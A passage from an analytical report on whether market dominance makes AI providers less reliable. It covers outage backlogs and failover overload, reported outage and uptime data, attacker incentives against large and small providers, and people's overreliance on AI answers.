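A service that has recovered from a fault still has to process the requests that built up during it. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second, normally receives 80, and stops for ten minutes. By then 48,000 requests are waiting. It has capacity for only 20 extra requests a second, so it needs 40 minutes to clear them. If it normally receives 95 a second, clearing the backlog from the same ten-minute fault takes over three hours.

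Programs rarely wait that long. Many give up after a few seconds and send the request again, and when thousands do so at once, engineers call it a retry storm. If every program makes three extra attempts, a service that normally receives 80 requests a second can receive 320. It also spends time answering callers that have already given up. If this wastes a fifth of its work, its useful capacity drops from 100 requests a second to 80, which leaves no room to clear the backlog, and the overload can continue after engineers have fixed the original fault.

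Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, recommends that customers limit their retries and install circuit breakers, software that temporarily stops sending requests to a failing service. He adds that AI agents make the problem worse, because a failed request may lose several minutes of work and leave changes half made.

Retry storms can hit a service of any size, but a very large system may take longer to restart. In February 2017 an operator at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, entered a wrong value and removed too many servers from the storage service S3. According to Tauschek, recovery took more than four hours because AWS had not fully restarted those large systems in years.

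### When a leader's customers move to a rival

Suppose a leading provider has 70 users and capacity for 100, and a rival has 10 users and capacity for 15, so they run at similar loads of 70% and 67%. If the rival fails and all its users move to the leader, the leader's load rises to 80% and everyone still gets an answer. If the leader fails, the rival has room for only five of the leader's 70 users. If a quarter of them move to the rival, it has 27.5 users and collapses too.

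If the same 80 users are spread evenly over eight providers with capacity for 15 each, and one provider fails, its ten users divide among the other seven. Their load rises from 67% to 76%, and none of them fails.

Concentration here makes the small rival more likely to fail but leaves the leader's failure rate unchanged. If the leader fails in 1% of months and a quarter of its users always move to the rival when it does, the rival's failure rate rises from 1% to about 2%. The effect grows as more of the leader's customers arrange failover, so a precaution that is sensible for each customer can overload the backup they all chose.

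The rival can protect itself by turning newcomers away, but then it cannot serve as a backup. To take in a quarter of the leader's users, it would need nearly twice its present capacity, and the extra would sit idle almost all the time. Tauschek advises businesses to keep a contract and some capacity active with a second provider, which means paying for some of that idle capacity in advance. A later section covers lock-in, which determines how easily customers can switch.

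### What users report

The broadest comparison of AI outages comes from Ookla, which measures internet performance and runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the study, which analysed 3.72 million reports from the United States between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla classed a day as a "high-signal disruption day" for a service if it received more than ten times its median daily number of reports over the whole period.

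ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. ChatGPT had four of the five highest daily report counts, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but its median daily count was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier.

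If market share caused outages, ChatGPT should have had the worst record. In Similarweb's estimates, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, its share of visits to AI chatbot websites was 77.6% in May 2025 and 53.7% in April 2026. Claude's went from 1.37% to 7.95%. So most of the disruption was at a service with less than a tenth of the visits, whose share had grown almost sixfold in a year. (Web visits leave out business customers who use the API, where Anthropic is much stronger.)

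Ookla's measure exaggerates the contrast, though, because it compares each service with its own past. Suppose one user in 1,000 reports a problem every day. A service with 10,000 users gets 10 reports a day. If it has 10,000 users for eight months and then 200,000 for seven, its median stays at 10, and each later day, with 200 reports, counts as a disruption day even though the service is as reliable as before. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about two-fifths of the way through the period, so its median was probably low. ChatGPT had a huge audience and a high median, so it needed a much bigger spike in reports for a day to count as a disruption.

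Reports of problems with Claude averaged 2,830 a day in March 2026, and the month's total was almost three times February's, according to *Ookla*, a post on IEEE ComSoc's blog for communications engineers. Claude's audience was growing fast but probably did not triple in a month, so either the service got worse or publicity made people more likely to report problems.

User reports can't separate those explanations, and they reveal little about causes. As NoCode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* points out, a user who reaches a usage limit may see the same thing as one whose server has crashed. IEEE ComSoc lists several places where a fault could occur, including the login page, the software that assigns requests to machines, and the underlying cloud provider. A hospital worker whose note-taking tool runs on Claude will probably report the tool, if they report anything.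 People also don't report a wrong answer to Downdetector if they believed it.

Reports could not reveal the cause of the problem on ChatGPT's largest day, 2 December. OpenAI told CNBC that a routing misconfiguration caused it, according to Code Mastery Centre's *What Caused the December 2025 ChatGPT Outage?* (2025). Routing software decides which machine handles each request, so an error in it can cut users off even when the machines have plenty of capacity.

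### The surge to Claude in March 2026

The closest real case to the failover example began in late February 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the US Department of Defense unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then announced that it would deploy its own models on the military's classified networks. Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads* (2026) reports that Claude climbed from 42nd to first among free apps in the US App Store within a few weeks. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a single day on 28 February.

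On Monday 2 March, Claude's website stopped working for users around the world. Anthropic said daily sign-ups had tripled since November, free users had grown by more than 60% since January, and paying subscribers had more than doubled that year.

Many people blamed the outage on an overload, which would fit its timing, but Tech Newsday gives no cause. Anthropic said in its notice that the API was still working. An extreme shortage of chips would probably have affected the API too, unless Anthropic had set some aside for business customers. Reports peaked around noon in Britain, or 4 a.m. in California, so the failure did not come at the busiest time of the American day. A surge could still have overwhelmed a smaller part of the system, such as the login service.

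Claude also had frequent problems before the surge. The *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) from IsDown, which tracks service outages, counted 24 incidents totaling about 89 hours at Anthropic in January, and 14 totaling about 45 hours at OpenAI. IsDown warns that a provider with more incidents may simply report them more openly.

### Published uptime

Providers publish uptime, the percentage of time a service was available, usually over the last 90 days. OpenAI (2026) gave figures for December 2025 to March 2026. Remote OpenClaw's blog post *Is Claude down?* (2026) recorded Anthropic's figures in April, and Anthropic (2026) published later ones in June and August. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected both companies' figures in early September.

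| Date of figure (2026) | ChatGPT | OpenAI's API | claude.ai | Claude's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 99.91% | 99.99% | n/a | n/a |
| 16 April | n/a | n/a | 98.73% | 98.94% |
| 10 June | n/a | n/a | 98.82% | 99.17% |
| 26 August | n/a | n/a | 99.36% | 99.46% |
| Early September | 99.64% | 99.94% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

ChatGPT's March figure amounts to about two hours of downtime over 90 days, and claude.ai's April figure to about 27 hours. By September, the figures were about eight hours for ChatGPT and 13 for claude.ai. The bigger provider was more reliable both times, but its lead was much smaller by September. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the availability of Claude's API at about 99.05% in late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and called that substandard for business use.

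Anthropic's trend over time is more useful than a comparison between providers, because a provider may have become large by being reliable. Claude's share of web visits kept rising after April, to 11.7% in Similarweb's October estimate, while its downtime halved. Pingoru (2026), an independent tracker of status pages, recorded 36 incidents for Claude in April, 44 in July, 22 in August and nine in September. Claude's growing market share therefore didn't keep making it less reliable. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's capacity caught up with demand.

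Anthropic rented a great deal of extra computing capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month for one data centre. No published figures connect that lease to the better uptime, and Anthropic may also have fixed faults unrelated to capacity.

At OpenAI, by contrast, the number of incidents rose. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) lists 29 in April and 43 in October, although ChatGPT's share of web visits hardly changed. The count covers all of OpenAI's products, so new products alone could have raised it.

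The providers calculate these percentages themselves, and they don't treat every outage equally. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* that OpenAI counts a partial outage, which affects only some users, at 30% of its length, so a 100-minute partial outage adds 30 minutes to its recorded downtime. Notebookcheck also found that official notices appear later than users' complaints.

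### An earlier period when ChatGPT was growing fastest

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published through August 2024. As visits to ChatGPT grew, its outages increased, and its incidents increased even more. A shortage of capacity would produce this pattern, but any two things that grow over time will look related, and OpenAI was also adding features that could break and perhaps reporting problems more fully.

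One study concludes that ChatGPT's failures took longer to resolve than Claude's but happened less often, measuring frequency by the time from the start of one incident to the start of the next. Its outage counts don't support the claim about frequency. ChatGPT had 70 outages in 19 months, or 3.7 a month, and Claude had 30 in 14 months, or 2.1 a month. With partial outages weighted at 30%, ChatGPT lost about 144 minutes a month and Claude about 70.

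In 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT was the dominant chatbot and its traffic was growing dramatically, so either its dominance or its growth could have caused its worse record. In early 2026, the fast-growing service with a small share had more trouble than the dominant one. Growth therefore fits the record in both periods, while market share fits it only in the first.

Chu and colleagues also found strong weekly cycles in the failures of both companies. Heavier use on working days could explain this, but so could new software releases, which also happen mostly on working days and sometimes break something.

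Chu and colleagues closely examine a major ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, nine days after OpenAI let people use ChatGPT without an account. The outage lasted three hours. Engineers needed 2.7 hours to find the fault, compared with a typical 0.65 hours, and ten minutes to apply the fix. Chu and colleagues don't attribute the outage to the new users. If larger systems are generally harder to diagnose, a dominant provider could have longer outages without having more of them, but one slow investigation is weak evidence for that.

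### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, were all down. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that individual outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to be down at once. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), seven hours ahead of California.

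| Service | Start of trouble | End of trouble | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | Shortly after 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error, mostly fixed by 15:17 |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None; Google logged no incident |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the three companies' explanations, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok. The evidence for trouble at Gemini is weaker because it comes from user reports and outside monitoring.

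Claude and Grok went down within ten minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that Anthropic leases computing from SpaceXAI. Anthropic has not said whether the Memphis fault caused its outage. The two services may not share a building, because Constantin reports that SpaceX rented out the Colossus 1 data centre after failing to make it work properly for Grok. A site-wide power or network failure could still affect both, and a shared cause in Memphis seems the most likely explanation for the two outages.

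ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes later. People locked out of Claude and Grok may have moved to ChatGPT, but in the failover example the leader absorbs its rivals' users easily, and OpenAI blamed routing. The timing could also plausibly be a coincidence. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI logged 55 incidents in July and August, nearly one a day. At that rate, an incident has about a one-in-ten chance of starting in any three-hour period, though few are as large as this one.

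Gemini's reported problems match the failover example best. They coincided almost exactly with the half-hour when OpenAI's routing error kept people off ChatGPT, which is when ChatGPT users would have switched to Gemini. Tauschek considers this kind of spillover possible but unproven. Downdetector received only about 500 reports for Gemini, compared with a peak of more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, so if many users did switch, Gemini handled most of the extra traffic.

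Some news coverage blamed a failure in an eastern US region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but Notebookcheck found no entry for it in Microsoft's official incident history. Without full reports from the companies, outsiders can't tell whether that morning's outages had one cause, two or three.

### Cloud failures beneath the AI services

Two failures in October 2025 had better-documented causes. On 20 October two automated processes in AWS's database service, DynamoDB, interfered with each other and emptied its address record for a region in the eastern United States, so programs could not find the database. According to Tauschek, the fault spread to the services that start new servers, balance traffic and check identities, and lasted more than 14 hours. Backlogs delayed recovery after the database returned. The outage disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat and Slack, among other services.

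Ookla counted more than 315,000 US reports about AWS that day, nearly five times the number ChatGPT received on its worst day. On 29 October, a failure in Front Door, the Azure service that directs web traffic to customers' applications, led to nearly 96,000 reports.

In the beta-factor model, a shared cloud raises β, the share of failures that providers have in common. A cloud's failures also add to each provider's own failure rate, whether the provider has 1% of the AI market or 60%. A small provider may find these failures harder to avoid, because renting and managing computers from several clouds is expensive. Anthropic now sells access to Claude directly and through AWS, Microsoft and Google, and its status page tracks each route separately (Anthropic, 2026). When one of those clouds fails, a customer who has prepared for it can reach the same model through another.

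Two suppliers can still share a hidden dependency. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty settings update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, runs its own global network, but one of its storage products relied on an outside supplier that failed during the Google incident. As a result, several Cloudflare services, including one for running AI models, broke down for almost two and a half hours.

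## Whether size attracts more attacks

Most outages are accidents, but attackers choose their targets, and they may prefer a provider with many customers. If they do, dominance raises the provider failure rate, p, for at least one of the five kinds of failure, the security breach.

An attacker who is after money should attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

chance of success × value per user × users reached > cost of the attack

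Suppose an attack on an AI provider costs $1,000,000 to prepare, and each percentage point of the provider's market share is worth $50,000 to the attacker. With a 40% chance of success, the expected gain is $20,000 per point, so the attack is profitable only against a provider with more than 50% of the market. With a 10% chance, the expected gain is $5,000 per point, or $500,000 for a provider with the whole market, so the attack would lose money at any market share.

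| Chance of success | Expected gain per point of share | Share above which the attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $30,000 | 33% |
| 40% | $20,000 | 50% |
| 25% | $12,500 | 80% |
| 10% | $5,000 | Never |

A provider that grows from 50% of the market to 80% has to cut the attacker's chance of success from 40% to 25% to remain an unprofitable target. If it does, its growth has not made an attack more likely.

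The formula describes criminals better than it describes spies. A government that wants to read one ministry's messages will attack whichever provider the ministry uses, and a competitor that wants to steal a model cares how good the model is, not how many customers the provider has.

### The argument over Microsoft's dominance

Security experts debated the same question in 2003, when nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called this a monoculture and said it endangered society. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had spoken out against Microsoft during its antitrust case, published the report.

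Much of the paper is about the severity of attacks. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, was likely to work on the next computer it reached because nearly all computers had the same flaws. But Geer and colleagues also argued that dominance made the software worse. They thought Microsoft tied its programs tightly together to make them hard to replace, which made them very complex. They estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competitors' systems. They expected 15 to 35 times as many flaws, because experts often say that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. They did not check this figure, which comes from a rule of thumb, against a count of actual flaws.

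They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry. In the example above, a 50% cap would stop the attack if it had a 40% chance of success. If the chance were 60%, the cap would create two targets instead of one, because two providers with half the market each would both be worth attacking.

Geer argued more directly that size attracts attacks in a 2004 debate text on the website of USENIX, an association of computing researchers. Comparing computers to living things, he wrote that "the bigger and juicier you are, the more predators you will attract." The analyst Michael Gartenberg, one of his critics, agreed on this point. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Gartenberg said attackers would follow users to any alternative that became popular, and recalled that viruses had plagued Macs when Apple had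 a double-digit market share in the early 1990s. He concluded that replacing Windows would only move the problem.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later found three flaws in its argument, though he still thought monocultures were dangerous. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that computers running the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is also expensive, and one system secured by experts is safer than two looked after by less skilled staff. Finally, a second system adds little protection and gives attackers another way in.

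That last point matters to customers who use two AI providers for failover. If each provider has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year and the customer sends the same data to both, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1.99%. The second provider protects against outages but nearly doubles the risk of a leak.

Securosis, a security research firm, sided with Ranum for its own reasons. It argued that companies had become good at restoring hacked systems from backups and that small vendors' software had the same kinds of flaws as Microsoft's. It also pointed to Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked industrial control programs few people had heard of. Stuxnet's makers chose those programs because of who used them, so a small market share offered no protection.

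### When attackers turn to less common systems

In 2008 Adam O'Donnell, then at the security company Cloudmark, used game theory to work out when criminals would start writing malware for Macs instead of Windows PCs. According to Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011), he assumed that antivirus programs stop 80% of attacks on PCs, that no Mac has antivirus software, and that a hacked Mac is worth as much to a criminal as a hacked PC.

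Let m be the Macs' share of all computers. An attack on PCs gets through to (1 − 0.8) × (1 − m) of all computers, and an attack on Macs gets through to m. These shares are equal when m is one-sixth, or about 16.7%. Below that, attackers should ignore Macs.

If antivirus programs stopped 90% of attacks on PCs, the same calculation would give a threshold of one-eleventh, or about 9%. (Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reports O'Donnell's figure for that case as about 6%, which doesn't follow from his assumptions.) So when the leader improves its defences, its smaller rivals become targets at a lower market share. Suppose the leading AI provider has 60% of the market and attacks on it succeed 10% of the time, while a rival has 10% of the market and attacks on it succeed 70% of the time. An attacker could then expect to reach 6% of the market by attacking the leader and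 7% by attacking the rival, so the rival is the better target.

O'Donnell's prediction was tested in April 2012, when a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. According to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), Macs then had a share of about 11%, well short of the predicted tipping point. The outbreak doesn't refute the model, because the tipping point would be 11% if antivirus programs stopped about 88% of attacks on PCs. But Flashback also got in through a flaw in Apple's version of Java that had been patched in other versions in January. Apple's delay in patching probably mattered as much as the number of Macs.

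The model leaves out the effort of changing targets. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, a security researcher said that Windows 7 and the Mac's operating system were about equally hard to break into, but that criminals could buy ready-made tools for attacking Windows and had to build their own for Macs. A leader may therefore go on attracting most of the attacks after a rival has become the better target according to the model. This effect should be weaker among AI models if the same weaknesses turn up in several of them, as the evidence on correlated errors suggests.

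### Hacked websites

Websites are useful for comparing market share with attack rates because millions of them run on a few content management systems, which are programs for publishing pages without writing code. ITPro's *90% of hacked CMS sites in 2018 were powered by WordPress* (2019) reports an analysis of 18,302 infected websites by the security firm Sucuri. In 2018, WordPress had about 60% of the content management system market, but about 90% of the hacked sites with such a system used it.

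If attackers chose sites at random, WordPress would have accounted for 60% of the hacked sites on Sucuri's list. It accounted for 90%, so a WordPress site was about six times as likely to be on the list as a site on another system. The year before, WordPress accounted for 83%, which makes the ratio only about three. Its market share had hardly changed, so something else must have nearly doubled the ratio. If WordPress users are more likely than others to call Sucuri for help, both ratios overstate how much more often WordPress sites are hacked.

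Vasek and Moore (2014), in *Identifying Risk Factors for Webserver Compromise*, avoided that problem by comparing a random sample of about 200,000 web servers with servers that criminals had hacked to host fake login pages or send visitors to unlicensed pharmacies. The larger a content management system's market share, the more likely criminals were to have hacked a server running it.

Vasek and Moore also found that servers with outdated versions of WordPress were less likely to have been victims than servers with newer ones, even though old software usually has more known flaws. They present evidence that attackers ignored the old versions because few sites still used them. This is the best evidence here that popularity itself attracts attacks. However, sites that nobody updates may also have fewer visitors, which would make them less useful to a criminal whatever software they ran.

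A breach at an AI provider could expose every customer at once, whereas breaking into one website gives an attacker only that website, so a provider's size should matter more to attackers. But a provider that runs its model on its own machines can also fix a flaw for all its customers together. PC owners had to install Microsoft's patches themselves, and the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

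### LiteLLM, copied models and the European warning

In March 2026 attackers planted code in two releases of LiteLLM to steal passwords and access keys. LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program send requests to many providers' models in the same format. Developers download it tens of millions of times a month, which made it valuable to the attackers, but they seem to have picked it because they already had a way in rather than because it was popular. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that they ran on their own code and that the same attackers had compromised days earlier.

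LiteLLM doesn't develop models, so the case provides little evidence about whether dominant providers attract attacks. It does illustrate Schneier's point about diversity. Companies often install the library to switch between providers, and a program that holds the keys to several providers is a more attractive target than one that holds the key to only one.

Copying a provider's model is a more direct attack on the provider. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Claude then received less than a tenth of visits to AI chatbot websites. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot, so the copiers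 seem to have chosen Claude for its quality rather than its popularity.

Dominant providers often have good models, because good models attract customers, but a small provider with an excellent model faces the same problem. Copying also isn't a failure in any of the five senses. It costs the provider money, but customers still get their answers, and the copier gets only the model's outputs, not its parameters or other customers' data.

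The third case is a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the European Union's financial system. ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) says the board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), the board found that the most advanced models can discover software flaws, write programs that exploit them and carry out whole attacks without human help.

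This finding is about the attackers' tools. According to Investment Executive's *Frontier AI is a threat to financial sector*, the board is also concerned that the leading providers are American, which leaves the EU strategically dependent on them. Neither concern is that attackers prefer large providers.

Cheaper attacks may shift some of the danger to smaller companies. In the earlier example, the leader has 60% of the market and an attack on it has a 10% chance of success, while the rival has 10% of the market and an attack on it has a 70% chance. If a successful attack gains the attacker $50,000 per point of market share, the expected gain before costs is $300,000 at the leader and $350,000 at the rival. Neither is worth attacking when an attack costs $1,000,000. If AI cuts the cost to $320,000, only the rival becomes a profitable target.

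### What size does for defence

A team that watches for intruders costs about the same whether it protects a thousand customers or a million, so a large company can afford a better one. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) mention in *Efficient Cyber Risk* that JPMorgan spends roughly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and has 3,000 people working on it. A bank a hundredth of its size that spent and hired in proportion would have $6 million a year and 30 people.

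Brolley and colleagues model a contest between an attacker, who decides how much to spend on an attack, and financial platforms, which decide how much to spend on security. Let V be what the attacker would gain from a successful attack, and let S be the strength of the defence, measured as the sum the attacker must spend for a 63% chance of success. If the attacker spends the amount that maximises profit, their formula gives:

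chance of a successful attack = 1 − S/V

If S is as large as V, the attacker spends nothing. If V is $100 million and S is $80 million, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. If the platform then doubles in size and V rises to $200 million, the chance of success rises to 60% if S stays at $80 million, stays at 20% if S also doubles, and falls to 5% if S rises to $190 million.

Size makes a breach more likely only if a provider's defences grow more slowly than what attackers stand to gain. In a model by Brolley and colleagues, a single platform in a large market defends itself well enough that attackers succeed less often than they do against two competing platforms. In a small market, the single platform spends too little on security. Customers of the large monopoly are still worse off, because their fees rise by more than the extra security is worth to them. The researchers prefer to keep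 the competitors and require each to spend a minimum on security. They offer the lower breach rate of large monopolies as a prediction for others to test. It depends on customers correctly foreseeing how much security their fees will buy, which an AI provider's customers can seldom do.

Leading AI companies also get help finding security flaws that smaller ones mostly don't. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, and found two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Government testers have worked with Anthropic too, so the help seems to go to companies with very capable models, whatever their market share.

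Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) point out in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that an antivirus company or email service with more users sees new threats sooner, and so protects each user better. But large organisations are slower to fix flaws. In a sample of 300 companies, those with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 47 days longer than those with up to 500 to patch half of the flaws that attackers weren't yet exploiting.

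Their main worry is that even a strong defence eventually fails if enough people attack it. Suppose a large company stops 99.9% of attacks and a small one stops 75%. If each faces one attack, the large company is far safer. But if the large company faces 287 attacks and the small one still faces one, each has about a 75% chance of stopping every attack. If the large company faces more than 287, its customers would be safer with the small one.

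The calculation overstates the risk to large companies because it treats every attack as independent. Many attacks repeat the same trick, and a company that has stopped a trick once can usually stop it again. Even so, with these figures, a leader whose defences are that much better would need to attract nearly 300 times as many attacks as its small rival before size became a disadvantage. AI providers don't publish the attack counts that would show whether any of them does.

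## Trust that reduces checking

Customers and testers can find a provider's faults before an attacker does, but people look less carefully at what they trust. In this section, failure means a serious fault in a model's behaviour that remains because nobody has noticed it, such as repeatedly giving wrong drug doses for small children.

Trust can be reflexive in two senses. It can be automatic, as when a tired clerk accepts a fluent answer without checking it. It can also reinforce itself, as when a company trusts a provider because other companies do, and its choice then reassures the next company. Automatic trust may be just as strong towards a provider with 1% of the market as towards one with 60%. Trust based on other companies' choices should grow with a provider's market share, so it is the more likely link between dominance and failure.

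### How hidden faults build up

Suppose updates to a model add λ hidden faults a month, and each hidden fault has a chance μ per month that someone finds it and the provider repairs it. If the model contains S hidden faults, then:

monthly change in S = λ − μS

The number of hidden faults, S, stops changing when it reaches λ/μ. If 12 new faults appear each month (λ) and people have a 30% chance of finding each hidden fault that month (μ), S settles at 40, because 30% of 40 is 12. If people check less and μ falls to 15%, S settles at 80. If each hidden fault has a 2% chance per month of causing a serious failure, the provider's rate of serious failures doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 a month.

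Nobody would notice this at first. When checking halves, the model still has 40 hidden faults, but people find only six a month instead of 12. The provider seems to be improving, which gives its customers another reason to check less. As hidden faults accumulate, the number found climbs back to 12 a month, so a steady rate of reported faults doesn't show that people are checking well.

Customers do only part of the checking, though. If the provider's own staff account for 20 of the 30 percentage points in μ, and customers halve their share, μ falls to 25% and the stock rises from 40 to 48. Customers' checking also helps remove a fault only if they report it. A nurse who corrects a wrong dose without reporting it protects the patient but leaves the fault in place for every other hospital. So a drop in customers' checking always lets more wrong answers do harm, but it raises the provider failure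 rate only if customers report fewer faults to the provider.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people attempted puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly but confidently. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong.

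Shaw offers an explanation in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Human experts hedge and sometimes admit they don't know, which prompts the listener to think. An AI model gives few such signals.

Trusting the assistant was still reasonable. It raised people's scores by about 25 points when it was right and lowered them by about 14 when it was wrong, so an assistant that is right more than about 36% of the time would have helped on average. Leading models do far better than that on such puzzles, and as their mistakes become rarer, an individual gains less by looking for them. If checking an answer takes two minutes and a missed mistake wastes an hour, checking saves time only when more than one answer in 30 is wrong. A user whose model is wrong once in 100 answers therefore saves time by skipping the check, even though that check might have exposed a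 fault affecting a million other people.

People who question AI advice often reject correct answers. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They were therefore wrong in at least 36% of trials, compared with 25% if they had accepted all the advice. If they had reported every answer they rejected, the provider would have received about two false alarms for each real fault.

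*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could decline any of them. The questions were ones that AI would almost always get wrong, which removed the sensible reason for trusting it. In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined 36% of the time and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with 310 people, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In a further experiment with 812 people, those with AI were right 10% of the time, compared with 28% for those without, yet those with AI had an average confidence of 76 points, compared with 30 for those without.

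In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it. People declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI. This has some bearing on dominance because large companies are better placed to show people answers they didn't ask for. Google, for instance, shows AI-written summaries above its search results.

Money and feedback only partly reduce overreliance on AI. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for a correct answer and took ten cents for a wrong one. In an experiment that reminded 843 people of the stakes before every question, this raised the rate at which AI users declined to answer from 2% to 8%, while people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41% of the time. Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback on each answer. Among 450 people, this raised the share of wrong advice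 they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. Office workers may do worse, because they seldom learn the same day which answers were wrong.

Expertise also reduces over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public recruited online on a tutoring task. When the AI gave a verdict without an explanation, tutors still accepted 66% of its wrong advice, compared with 75.5% for the public.

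### Whether a famous name lowers checking

None of these experiments compared a famous provider with an obscure one, so they are evidence only of automatic trust. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a consumer survey that comes closer to measuring the effect of a name. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it, 54% ranked it among the three AI platforms they trusted most. The equivalent figure for Gemini was 60%. Brand recognition is the likely reason for this trust.

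People who trust AI more also tend to check it less. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a participant whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This doesn't show that a famous name makes people check less, because Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI generally, and the consumer survey found that this hardly differs between platforms. Between 35% and 37% of each major platform's users trusted AI in general. The difference was in how people ranked the companies against each other, and none of these studies tested whether a higher rank leads people to accept more wrong answers.

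People can also rely on AI that they don't trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered human experts more competent than AI, but they asked the AI anyway because it was always available and asking it wasn't embarrassing. If convenience matters more than reputation, a dominant provider could still reduce checking by having its AI built into software that people already have open.

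The evidence that other people's use lowers checking is even weaker. In an online experiment reported in *Would I regret being different?* (2025), choosing AI made people feel more regret, but less so when the researchers presented AI use as normal. Regret might keep people careful, but the finding is about how they felt, not how many errors they caught. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which users check less as they see more of their peers accept answers unchecked. The simulation is built on the assumption that seeing this makes unchecked use feel normal, so it can show what follows from that assumption but not whether it is true.

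Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving two groups the same answers, some of them wrong, and labeling them with a famous provider's name for one group and an unknown name for the other. They could tell a third group that a billion people use the product. If the famous name or the user count made people catch fewer mistakes, dominance would have a measurable effect on μ.

### When customers copy each other's choice

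Trust based on other people's choices can also decide which provider becomes dominant. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how people who each reason sensibly can all end up copying a mistake. In an information cascade, people ignore their own information because the choices others have already made seem to outweigh it.

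Suppose companies choose in turn between providers A and B, one of which is better. Each company runs a test that points to the better provider 70% of the time. The company can see which provider earlier companies chose, but not their test results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

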